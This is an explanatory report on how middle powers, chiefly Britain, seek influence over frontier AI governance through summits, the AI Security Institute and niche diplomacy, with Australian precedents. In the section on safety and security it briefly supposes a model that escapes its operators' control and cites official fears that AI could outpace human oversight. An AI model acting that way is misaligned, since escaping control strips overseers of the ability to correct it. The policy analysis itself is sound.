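# Middle powers in global AI governance: the UK's AI safety role and whether such roles outlast governments

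## Who builds advanced AI and who tries to govern it

AI governance means the laws, agreements, tests and company promises meant to steer how firms build artificial intelligence and how others use it. Firms in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable systems. Other governments still want a say, and some have tried to gain one by taking on a particular job, such as hosting summits, testing models or writing rules. In 2023 Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and set up a state body to test advanced models, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). Three prime ministers have since overseen Britain's role. It is still unclear how much influence the role brings and whether it can outlast the governments that maintain it.

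### Frontier AI

Advanced AI here means general-purpose AI models, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define as models that can perform a wide variety of tasks instead of one specialised function. The same model may write software, summarise a legal file and operate a computer. Developers train a model by running very large amounts of text, images and other data through a network of simple processing units. Whenever the network makes a mistake, they adjust its "weights", the strengths of the connections between units. Further training then refines the model for particular uses. The work needs specialised chips and scarce engineers, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

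Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains them. As the technology improves, a model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next.

The phrase "frontier AI" became common in policy debates in 2023. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) set out the reasoning in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy. The computing power that went into the most capable models was growing about fourfold a year, and only a few firms could afford it. A government worried about severe harm could therefore limit its rules to a handful of models and leave most AI companies alone. Critics objected that such rules would centralise power and chase speculative dangers. Thresholds based on computing power also go out of date, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less of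 it. The term stuck anyway, and OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft named their joint industry body the Frontier Model Forum.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

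### Why the developers are in two countries

Computing power, or "compute", explains most of the concentration. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running survey by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving under a fifth for everyone else. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. Catching up is also harder because new capacity doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

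Spending is just as lopsided. The same five companies (Google through its parent, Alphabet) expect capital spending of more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The European Union, with 27 member states, plans up to seven large AI computing centres, which it calls gigafactories, using about €30 billion of public and private money, roughly a twentieth of that sum. South Korea has done better than most countries of its size. Its science ministry counts eight notable South Korean models in 2025, against 59 from the United States and 35 from China. But notable models are not necessarily frontier models, and Brookings judges the Korean ones to be below the best American and Chinese systems.

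US export controls restrict China's access to the best chips, and its own industry cannot make up the difference. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026. Smuggled chips may have supplied around a third of China's total compute through 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. Yet the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). American officials attribute the narrow gap partly to "distillation", the training of a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs, but Beijing rejects the charge.

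That gap matters a good deal to countries with no frontier developer of their own. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the weights and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. If such models stay close to the frontier, a government that loses access to American systems has a cheap fallback. If they drop behind, it does not. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, calls this distance the "frontier premium" and treats it, together with the speed of progress, as one of the two things on which a middle power's strategy should depend. (A middle power, for the moment, is a country that cannot match the United States or China but can still sway particular international issues.)

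### Bearing the risk without holding the controls

An AI model can cause harm outside the country where it was trained. In November 2026 a cyberattack disrupted Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, and forced the government to take some services offline. Burnham told Parliament that the attackers had used AI tools, the Associated Press reported, though the authorities did not yet know who the attackers were.

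A government in Britain's position has few ways to prevent this at the source. A state needs legal power over a company to license it to train or release models, and the US or Chinese government holds that power over most frontier developers. Other states can restrict what people sell or use on their own territory, but this does little against an attacker abroad. Open-weight models are even harder to control, because nobody can recall them after release and users can remove their safeguards, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

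A country that depends on foreign AI developers can also lose access to models it wants. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, on 12 June 2026, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to the company's chief executive to put Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more limited public version, under export controls covering every location outside the United States and all foreign persons, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic could not screen users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).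 OpenAI held back the general release of its GPT-5.6 models in the same weeks, reportedly at the government's request. The US government later lifted the restrictions on both companies.

The interruption was short, but allies had no part in the decision to begin or end it. The June controls cut off the AI safety institutes that other governments had built to examine these systems, along with everyone else. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that this weakens the evidence governments would have to act on in a crisis.

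The American industry also depends on Europe, Japan and South Korea, which supply lithography machines, memory chips and materials it cannot do without. Winter-Levy thinks leverage at such chokepoints is valuable in almost every future and most valuable in the dangerous ones. But Brookings warns against using them to apply pressure, arguing that this would invite the confrontation that middle powers need to avoid. This leverage is available mainly to countries that make something the chip industry needs.

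The United States and China are each organising their own camps. The American one is Pax Silica, a supply-chain group with 24 signatories. China launched the World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2026 with 29 founding members. Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* reports that Kazakhstan joined both, and that the State Department has since said countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica while working in initiatives with a competing vision. President Donald Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. Countries that want to shape common rules therefore have to contend with US doubts about the value of such rules and the risk that joining one group will count against them in another.

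### Safety and security

This field distinguishes between AI safety and AI security. AI safety is the effort to prevent harm from accidents, misuse and loss of human control. AI security is the effort to prevent harm from hostile actors, such as criminals, terrorists and foreign states.

AI safety and AI security overlap when someone uses a model to do harm. A gang that writes malicious code with an AI system is a concern for both. A model that gives bad medical advice, or one that escapes its operators' control with no attacker involved, is only a safety problem. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish "malicious use" from "malfunctions", and classify loss of control as a malfunction.

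The evidence has been stronger for hostile uses of AI, where investigators can point to real attacks. Drawing on research published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems still lacked the capabilities for a loss of control. A year later, the official British view was more pessimistic. Burnham said the AISI believed, without being certain, that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Safety concerns that fall outside security have therefore become harder to set aside, although Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025.

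### What governments can use

The instruments differ mainly in whom they bind and what happens to someone who ignores them.

- A summit declaration lets governments put a shared view on record and agree to keep talking. No court can enforce it. The one that came out of Bletchley in 2023 had 29 signatories, and its chief novelty was that the United States and China were both among them.
- A voluntary company commitment can change what developers do within months, and it reaches firms that a government has no power to regulate. The company can also abandon it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 leading developers promised to write safety frameworks, and in 2025 twelve companies published or updated one.
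- A state testing institute gives a government its own evidence about a model, so that it need not take the developer's word. It cannot block a release unless a law gives it that power. Britain's tested over 30 models in roughly its first two years and shared the results mostly inside government and with the companies, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.
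- A treaty binds the states that ratify it under international law. Negotiation is slow, any state may stay out, and a treaty usually touches companies only through the national laws that members pass to carry it out.
- A binding law lets a state demand information, forbid conduct and punish offenders. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts duties on the providers of general-purpose models, and legislators first marked out the riskiest ones as those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

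Lawyers call declarations and voluntary commitments soft law. Smaller states like them partly because they take the fewest resources. Binding law gives a state much more influence over foreign developers if they cannot do without its customers. The EU's market is large enough for this, and access to it has changed the behaviour of large American technology companies. Brookings acknowledges this effect, although it argues that Europe regulates too much and builds too little.

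### Britain's position in early 2023

Britain had voted to leave the EU in 2016, so by 2023 it no longer had the EU's market behind it and had no vote on the AI Act, which was still under negotiation. Leaving also freed it to take another path. Boris Johnson's government chose an approach it called "pro-innovation", in which existing regulators would apply light-touch rules to particular uses of AI and nobody would regulate the development of the models themselves. Rishi Sunak's government kept to this in a white paper of March 2023, which called specific rules for the models behind systems such as ChatGPT premature. Britain's position was weak because, as Ritchie and colleagues point out, it lacked Washington's direct influence over the industry, the EU's market power and China's economic weight.

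Britain's great asset in AI was its people. DeepMind, which started in London in 2010, had become the most influential British AI company and one of the few laboratories working at the frontier. Google had bought it in 2014, so British ministers could seek advice from its staff and recruit from the talent around it, but its American parent had the final say over its models. Britain also had strong universities. The UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023) placed the country third in the world for investment and innovation in AI. The chair of the review panel, Zoubin Ghahramani, was both a Cambridge professor and a vice president of research at Google, which suggests how closely British expertise had become tied to American ownership.

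Britain's clear weakness was computing power. The panel found that in November 2022 Britain had 1.3% of global compute capacity and none of the world's 25 most powerful machines, and that after Brexit it could count on only limited access to future EU systems. An earlier UK government analysis put Britain's share of high-performance computing at 2.0% in 2019, down three-fifths in five years. These figures cover supercomputers of all kinds, so they are only a rough guide to Britain's supply of the chips companies use to train AI, but nothing suggests that it was better supplied with those.

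The shortage has continued. In 2026 OpenAI pulled out of a planned British data centre campus, citing regulation and energy costs, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. Britain had good researchers but few chips and no power over the main developers, so it was unlikely to win influence by building frontier models. Ritchie and colleagues report that the government knew this. Hosting and testing, by contrast, required resources the country already had.

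Three prime ministers have held office over the period in question, and only the change in 2024 brought a different party to power:

- Rishi Sunak (Conservative), from October 2022
- Keir Starmer (Labour), from July 2024
- Andy Burnham (Labour), from 20 July 2026

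## What a middle power is and what a diplomatic niche is

Diplomats have long used "middle power" for countries below the top rank that still have influence. Patrick (2026), in *The Middle Power Moment*, traces the term to Giovanni Botero, a sixteenth-century Italian diplomat who applied it to states strong enough to stand without help from others. Australian and Canadian officials revived it after the Second World War, when they wanted a distinct role for their countries in the United Nations. The term is fashionable again, but Patrick finds no agreed definition, thresholds or list of members.

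A middle power has to choose which international questions to spend its money and its ministers' time on, while a major power tries to have some influence on most of them.

### Resources, behaviour and self-description

The obvious way to identify middle powers is to rank countries by population, economic output and military strength. Gareth Evans, Australia's foreign minister from 1988 to 1996 and a defender of the term ever since, regards such rankings as only a starting point. In *Middle Power Diplomacy* (2019), he points out that Australia, which would be on everyone's list, had the 13th largest economy but only the 56th largest population. Norway, which would be on nearly everyone's list, ranked 28th by economy and 120th by population. Even if scholars agreed on how to weigh these figures, they would still have to choose where the middle starts and ends, because the figures contain no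 natural break.

Evans himself defines a middle power more loosely, as a state that lacks the economic or military strength to impose its policies on anyone but has enough ability, credibility and motivation to make a difference to international affairs.

Other scholars define middle powers by their behaviour. The standard account is *Relocating Middle Powers* (1993), by Andrew Cooper, Richard Higgott and Kim Richard Nossal. According to the summary in *Middle Powers and the Behavioural Model* (Efstathopoulos, 2018), middle powers prefer to present themselves as good international citizens, seek agreements among many states, and step in to manage crises. Their methods include concentrating on a few areas, leading through ideas and negotiating skill, and building coalitions with like-minded states. On this view, a rich and well-armed country that keeps out of international affairs is not a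 middle power.

The historian Adam Chapnick objected in 1999 that the behavioural definition is circular. It holds that "middle powers are those that practice middle power internationalism", while middle power internationalism is whatever middle powers do. Scholars had started with a few countries they already regarded as middle powers, chiefly Canada and Australia, and turned those countries' habits into a definition. No evidence could count against it, because a state that behaved differently would no longer be classed as a middle power. The definition is also hard to apply to countries such as Brazil or South Africa. Scholars must either rate them lower for not acting like Canada or loosen the criteria until they exclude very few states.

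Evans agrees about the circularity and gives Australia, his own country, as a difficult case. John Howard's government, in office from 1996 to 2007, rejected the language of middle powers and gave up much of the activism that went with it. If behaviour determines whether a country is a middle power, the change of government could have ended Australia's status in 1996, even though its size and wealth had not suddenly changed.

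Governments' descriptions of themselves are even less reliable, except as evidence of their ambitions. Alexander Downer, who followed Evans as foreign minister, thought "middle power" demeaning and preferred "pivotal". Penny Wong, from Evans's own Labor Party, said in 2019 that Australia was "better than middling". Efstathopoulos notes that policymakers have used the term to lend authority to very different foreign policies, some of which had little influence abroad. Other states claim to be major powers while behaving like middle ones.

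Efstathopoulos tries to repair the behavioural definition by adding effectiveness to it. A middle power must get results as well as pursue the right kind of diplomacy, and his standard is demanding. Without the country's involvement, an international arrangement would have to be less legitimate or work less well, a crisis would have to be harder to resolve, and certain coalitions would have to be impossible to form. He also expects a middle power to secure some of its core demands against the wishes of major powers.

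This makes the definition less circular, since a researcher can look for results without first deciding which countries are middle powers. But the researcher then has to guess what would have happened if the country had not taken part, which is usually hard. Status also depends on success, so a state might gain it in one negotiation and lose it in the next. The answer still depends on who is judging. Efstathopoulos thinks it is a mistake to class Norway and Denmark as middle powers based on their good works, whereas Evans would include Norway, and Singapore too, because they achieve so much for their size. Effectiveness is therefore an awkward way to classify countries, but it is a much better test of a particular claim, such as a British minister's claim that the UK leads on AI safety.

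### A definition for AI

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate models where companies create them, but whose market, regional influence or rules affect how others use them. Earlier writers reserved the term for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues dropped the wealth requirement because it excluded Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting demanding duties for AI providers.

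They count a jurisdiction as hosting a frontier developer if a company headquartered there has trained a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. This threshold comes from a Californian law and is ten times the figure in the EU's AI Act. France has Mistral AI and Canada has Cohere, but by outside estimates both companies were below the threshold as of 30 July 2026, so both countries qualify as middle powers.

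This definition is useful because it is not circular. Anyone can check where a company has its head office, and there are published estimates of how much computing power went into its models. The definition also reflects which countries have legal power over developers, which matters most for AI governance. However, it groups together countries as different as Kenya and Germany, and a single very large training run by Mistral could remove France from the category.

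Britain is hard to classify because of DeepMind. Schwab and colleagues include Britain among their twenty jurisdictions, which makes sense if the relevant developer is DeepMind's American parent, Google. British law applies to DeepMind's London offices and staff, but this gives Britain little control because Google could move the work elsewhere.

### Is Britain a middle power?

Judged by resources alone, Britain looks too powerful to be a middle power. The Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *Dancing between three elephants* credits it with the world's sixth-largest economy, the second-largest financial sector, an independent nuclear deterrent and a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, with a veto. Evans put Britain among the "major" powers, a tier between the great and middle powers, mainly because of its Security Council seat. But lists from the 1980s tended to class Britain as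 a middle power, because their compilers recognised only the United States and the Soviet Union as great powers and had no tier between great and middle.

Robert Seely, a former Conservative MP, argued on the website ConservativeHome in August 2026 that Britain is still a major power. He sorts states into five brackets and places Britain in the second, with France, Germany, Japan, India, Brazil and Russia, because of its alliances, language, law, science and intelligence services. He classes countries such as Spain, Sweden and Kenya as middle powers. He complains that a definition covering both Japan and New Zealand is "so elastic as to be meaningless". He concedes that Britain has run down its armed forces and risks becoming a lesser nation.

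Seely's complaint applies fully to the simplest definition. Maddox, O'Sullivan and Jenkins (2026), in *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy*, use "middle power" for any country of international influence other than the United States and China. That includes Britain, but also Russia and Japan. A rough definition is enough for their purpose, which is to give advice. They want Britain to admit that it is a mid-sized country, stop trying to do too much, and work with others caught between the two superpowers. Defense.info's *Residual Greatness* (2026) also places Britain in an "upper-middle-power tier" despite its nuclear weapons, but on the grounds that its economic weight has plateaued and that it can do less on its own than it once could.

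Britain's behaviour is mixed evidence that it is a middle power. It has invested heavily in summits and coalitions, as the behavioural definition requires. But in autumn 2026 Norway and Finland led a group of 20 countries and the EU in calling for measures to control frontier AI models, and Britain did not sign. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes all the signatories as arguably middle powers and Britain's absence as noticeable. At about the same time, Burnham promised the UN General Assembly that Britain would lead on a global AI agreement.

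British ministers have also been ambivalent about the label. As technology secretary in Starmer's government, Kendall (2026) spoke of working with "other so-called middle power nations" in her speech *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*. "Other" includes Britain in the group, but "so-called" distances her from the term. Burnham has since compared the challenge of AI to the global financial crisis, when, he said, Britain brought the world's leading economies together.

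Much of this dispute goes away once the question is about a particular issue. Britain's Security Council veto and nuclear weapons cannot make an American company hand over a model for testing. Britain is the third-largest AI market, behind the United States and China, according to The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*, but Anthropic still reportedly withheld its latest model from the AISI in 2026. Whatever its rank in defence, Britain is a middle power in Evans's sense on frontier AI, because it is too weak to impose its preferences but able to influence the outcome.

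The University of Bath's *The UK and Canada* points out that Britain's Security Council seat gives it diplomatic leverage that many middle powers lack. British officials also have working relationships in Washington and other capitals that a smaller state would struggle to build. If Britain succeeds in AI governance, its unusual size for a middle power may be part of the reason, so countries of Norway's size should be careful about copying it.

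### Niche diplomacy

A state that cannot influence everything can practise what Evans calls niche diplomacy, which he defines as concentrating resources on the areas most likely to bring worthwhile returns instead of trying to cover every area. The term owes much to *Niche Diplomacy*, a book that Andrew Cooper edited after the Cold War. Cooper (1997) accepted that great powers remained the most important source of initiative in world politics, but thought that secondary powers had gained more room for manoeuvre on particular issues. His notes cite one book on ecological niches and another on niche marketing, which suggests where the word came from.

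Evans expects two kinds of benefit, so a niche need not involve self-sacrifice. One is reciprocity, where a country that helps its neighbour with terrorism today may get help with refugees tomorrow. The other is reputation, which can help a country in unrelated areas. His example is Sweden, which is universally respected and has long been one of the world's biggest arms sellers.

Niche diplomacy requires a certain size. The diplomacy scholar Alan Henrikson, whom Efstathopoulos quotes, argues that countries with enough capacity to play a notable international role have developed it more fully than the very small countries people often associate with it. Efstathopoulos would also require a middle power to work in several important areas at once. A government can become the acknowledged expert on a subject that nobody else cares much about and gain very little from it.

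Britain's case for specialising is partly financial. Maddox and colleagues write that "the priority now is to prioritize", because public finances are tight and Britain has a long habit of overreach. They would have it pursue only a few global causes, including climate change and AI governance.

Several other kinds of influence resemble a niche, and governments often conflate them. Soft power is the ability to attract others through culture, language, values and reputation. Britain has plenty, and Seely cites the BBC World Service as an example. But soft power belongs to a country as a whole, while a niche involves a particular job on a particular issue. A foreign executive who admires the BBC has no special reason to let British officials test a model, but might have one if those officials are good at finding dangerous flaws.

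A hold on a supply chain is different again, because its leverage comes from the power to refuse. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government can refuse licences to export them. The ECFR's *Middle powerhouse* notes that the United States and China increasingly use control of essential goods in this way against their rivals. A diplomatic niche depends on offering something that others want, and withdrawing the offer usually does them limited harm.

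A diplomatic niche is easy to confuse with an industrial one because both involve specialising. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) recommends that middle powers consider specialising in one part of the AI supply chain. Kendall proposed to make Britain an "indispensable partner" by investing with allies in AI industries as well as by sharing the AISI's research. A hold on part of the supply chain does not bring diplomatic leadership by itself. Japan and South Korea have one, yet they joined Washington's group, Pax Silica. According to Brookings, this was because middle powers had built no comparable framework of their own.

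The EU's market power reaches beyond Europe when companies find it cheaper to follow European rules everywhere, which scholars call the Brussels Effect. This happened with data protection, because firms that had rebuilt their systems for Europe saw no point in keeping a weaker version for other markets. The effect may be weaker for AI. According to one argument that Schwab and colleagues review, a developer can sell the same model worldwide and give European customers extra paperwork. But the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and making a separate model for each market would be expensive. Either way, a country without a market of that size cannot copy the EU's approach.

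Finally, a government may host a meeting mainly for the prestige. Hosting can be part of a niche if the host chooses a subject it understands, shapes what the guests agree to and keeps working on the subject afterwards. Otherwise the benefits tend to end with the meeting. Evans warns that money and staff without ideas produce little more than "the appearance of activity". One test of a niche is whether other governments or companies would notice if the work stopped.

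### What makes a niche succeed

Evans thinks that middle power diplomacy needs opportunity, capacity, creativity and credibility to be effective. Later sections apply these conditions to Britain. The diplomacy that ended the international conflict over Cambodia illustrates them, and Evans (2016), in *Australia's Role as Peacemaker*, considers it Australia's best-remembered peacemaking achievement. Much of the account below comes from Evans, who ran the policy he is judging.

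By 1989 Cambodia had suffered mass killing under the Khmer Rouge, an invasion by Vietnam and a decade of civil war. The government of Hun Sen, which Vietnam had installed, was fighting a coalition of Prince Sihanouk, the politician Son Sann and the Khmer Rouge. Foreign powers backed each side, and a peace conference in Paris that year had failed over who would run the country until elections. The coalition wanted all four parties, including the Khmer Rouge, to share power. Evans explains in *Cambodia Then and Now* that Hun Sen's government and its backers would not accept this.

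#### Opportunity

Evans uses "opportunity" to mean that an idea must have some chance of winning support when a government proposes it. The Cold War was ending, which loosened the alliances behind the two Cambodian camps, and the failure in Paris had left the parties without a plan. A middle power has little control over such timing. *Middle Power Diplomacy* (2011), an earlier lecture by Evans, gives the counterexample of Myanmar. Australia floated sanctions there in the early 1990s with the same foreign ministry, the same minister and much the same resources as in the Cambodian case, but the proposal was premature and got nowhere.

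#### Creativity

Creativity means finding a way past a deadlock that the parties have been unable to break. On 24 November 1989, Australia proposed that the United Nations help run Cambodia's civil administration during the transition, as well as monitor the ceasefire. The factions then had much less to fight over, because none of them would have to hand the government to its enemies. In his original statement to the Australian Senate, Evans (1989) similarly suggested leaving Cambodia's disputed United Nations seat vacant or giving it to whichever body ran the transition.

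#### Capacity

Evans counts stamina as part of capacity, along with money, embassies and staff, because many workable proposals fail when the officials behind them get tired. In December 1989 he sent Michael Costello, a senior official in his department, on what was meant to be a quick visit to Hanoi. Evans recounts that Costello ended up holding thirty major meetings in thirteen countries over twenty-one days, and that the two men revised the plan every evening in response to objections.

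Indonesia's foreign minister, Ali Alatas, then called the parties to a meeting in Jakarta in February 1990 and invited Australia as a "resource delegation". In less than a month, Australian officials sent a technical mission to Cambodia and the Thai border and wrote 155 pages of working papers, which Evans says covered every element of a settlement in detail. Diplomats called them the Red Book after the colour of the binding. The atmosphere in Jakarta was poor, and Vietnam's foreign minister refused to reply to the Khmer Rouge delegate, whom he called a criminal. But the parties now had a detailed Australian text to argue over.

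#### Credibility

In Evans's account, credibility depends mainly on independence and consistency. Other governments must believe that a country is acting for itself and not as a front for a stronger ally. Evans thinks an ally of the United States can still meet this test if its priorities are its own. Australian officials could talk to everyone involved in Cambodia because Australia had accepted neither side's claim to the country's UN seat and, as Evans tells it, had no particular security or economic interests to protect there.

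Consistency means doing at home what one recommends abroad. In Evans's examples, Australia could press other countries to lower their trade barriers because it was opening its own economy, and its arguments against apartheid would have persuaded few people if its own record on race had stayed poor. Cambodia offers no real test of consistency, because Australia was not asking anyone to adopt a policy that it might have neglected itself.

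The parties signed the Paris Peace Agreement in 1991, and a UN transitional authority went into Cambodia with a force of about 16,000 under an Australian general, John Sanderson. According to Asialink's *Lessons from Cambodia’s Paris Peace Agreement 30 years on*, the agreement and the UN mission ended wars that had afflicted the former Indochina since 1946. They did less to fulfil hopes for democracy and human rights, and Evans himself has said that the agreements fell short of expectations, according to The Cambodia Daily's *Cambodia a sad tale 30 years after signing peace agreement*. Australia gave the large powers behind each camp a workable plan at the right time, but it is hard to say how much of the peace was Australia's doing, because those powers had to want a settlement and might have reached one by another route.

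### A closer parallel to AI

The treaty banning chemical weapons has more in common with AI governance, because private companies had much of the knowledge that negotiators needed. During the 1980s the talks stalled on technical problems. Many chemicals used in weapons also have ordinary industrial uses, and nobody had worked out how to inspect factories in a way governments and companies would accept. Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40* describes how Evans chaired a 1989 conference of representatives from 66 countries and the world's leading chemical firms. He then assembled a small team in Geneva, including a scientist, Mathews, who drafted the key technical and verification provisions.

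In March 1992 Australia presented a complete draft of the Chemical Weapons Convention, with proposed solutions to every unresolved issue and a plan for finishing the negotiations that year. Evans (1993) credited the skill and stamina of his diplomats and technical experts. He has also said the United States admitted it needed someone less alarming than itself to take the lead. Australia and 130 other countries signed the convention in January 1993, according to *Celebrating 32 Years of Australia's Commitment to the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2025), a notice from Australia's non-proliferation office (ASNO).

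Australia has to share the credit with Germany, however. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Adolf Ritter von Wagner, the German diplomat who chaired the working group, put together the compromise text that went to governments for final approval, and that the chief American negotiator urged all 39 countries in the talks to accept it without further changes.

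## Convening: how Britain became the host of AI safety diplomacy

Convening means gaining influence by choosing the subject, guests, timing and texts of an international meeting. It suited Britain, which was short of chips and had little legal power over developers, but a host needs guests who think the meeting is worth attending.

A host gains influence at each step of organising a summit. It chooses the problem, which largely settles which ministers and experts come and what would count as a good result. It chooses the guests, and therefore whose objections the meeting has to deal with. Once it sets a date, officials in other capitals start looking for something to announce by then. The host's staff also tend to write the first draft of any agreement, so other governments spend their time amending the host's ideas instead of proposing their own. But guests can still stay at home or refuse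 to sign, so a host that wants many signatures has to keep its requests modest.

### The subject and the date

Rishi Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023, during a visit to Washington. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* based Britain's case on an AI sector employing 50,000 people, third place in the world rankings and the freedom to act quickly outside the EU. It also included praise from the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, two of the companies whose models the summit would discuss. At that stage Sunak hoped for a global regulator based in Britain and a research centre like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, according to ITV's *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023), but he got neither. Verdict reported that he was asked in Washington why the United States would listen to a "mid-sized"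 country.

The G7, the OECD and the United Nations were already working on AI, and Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) describes complaints that Britain was adding one more process. The summit differed in its narrow focus on frontier AI. This meant a small meeting could include most of the companies and countries that built such models. Governments that disagree about privacy or free speech might also agree that nobody should be able to build a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. But the narrow focus left much less attention for job losses, discrimination and other present-day harms.

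Bletchley Park (2023), the wartime codebreaking centre north of London, announced on 24 August that it would host the talks on 1 and 2 November. Britain published a paper on the risks of frontier AI on 25 October, and Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute the next day. On 27 October seven developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, published their safety policies alongside a British guide to good practice. The G7 released a code of conduct for developers on 30 October, the same day President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Britain can claim credit for the company policies, which it had asked for, but its part in the G7 code and the executive order is much less certain.

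### The guest list and China

Verdict reported that Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, said only 100 people could attend because the venue was small. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) later put attendance at about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society.

Sunak's invitation to China was contentious. His predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to reconsider it and work with allies instead. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) quotes his reply that there could be no serious AI strategy without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. Days before the summit, it was still unclear whether China would come. The United States had just tightened its controls on chip exports, and President Xi Jinping had responded by launching an AI governance initiative.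 Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, presumes that Sunak cleared the invitation with the Americans.

China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology, and joined the declaration on the first day. Accounts of the second day conflict. Britain described the main meeting as one for "like-minded" governments, and the Associated Press reported in the Star Tribune that China did not attend. The Chinese science ministry said the next day that Wu had been at the ministerial meeting, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*. He was missing from Britain's list of participants and from the group photograph, and British officials refused to discuss individual countries. The South China Morning Post also reported that Chinese officials attended on both days but were not invited to a public meeting on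 security risks. Chinese officials were therefore probably at Bletchley Park on the second day, but they were absent from its public events.

The arrangement was useful to Sunak because he could show one document that China had backed and another that only allies had joined. Oliver Dowden, his deputy, had said on the first day that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions. But the allies-only document dealt with testing, the most practical subject at the summit, and the Chinese ministry would not say why China had not backed it.

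### What came out of Bletchley

Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed to the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and New Zealand joined a year later. The signatories included India, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and Kenya, as well as the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. The declaration warns that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if people deliberately misuse them or lose control of them. It gives developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. The governments promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies at home and meet again in 2024, but they accepted no limits on what anyone could build.

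The text shows some signs of its host's influence. It uses "frontier" to name the problem and calls for countries to consider a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation, which is Britain's label for its own domestic approach. Another government could have proposed "pro-innovation", but a host can easily add this kind of detail to a draft, and other countries are unlikely to bother removing it.

The second day's agreement was weaker than Sunak suggested when he called it a landmark. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is an unsigned chair's statement in which participants "recognised" and "acknowledged" things and governments said what they "plan" to do. Ten countries and the EU took part, along with ten companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately as the statement does. Governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outside evaluators test models "developed within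 their countries", both before and after release. Nearly all the models in question are developed in the United States. A government whose citizens use a model developed elsewhere is still responsible for protecting them, but the statement gives it no right to examine the model first.

Britain's gain was more specific, because it launched the AI Safety Institute at the summit and companies said they would let the institute test their next models before release. Accounts differ on who made this promise. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* counts seven companies, while Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) counts four and cites a Politico report that three of those had not provided access by late April 2024. *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar, 2023) also lists China, Brazil and India among the governments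 that agreed to pre-deployment testing, although they had joined only the declaration. When well-informed sources disagree this much about a promise, it is hard to enforce, even through public embarrassment.

As host, Britain also wrote the chair's summary, which only it had to approve. The summary lists proposals that went well beyond anything the guests had agreed. One was to put voluntary commitments on a legal footing. Another was to require developers to prove some models safe at "gates" before release. According to the summary, participants agreed to return to these ideas in South Korea and France.

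### The International AI Safety Report

The third product of Bletchley was a scientific report. Sunak took the idea from the UN's climate panel, which reviews research on behalf of governments. Britain's technology department commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the report and a group of academics to write it, advised by a panel of representatives from the participating countries.

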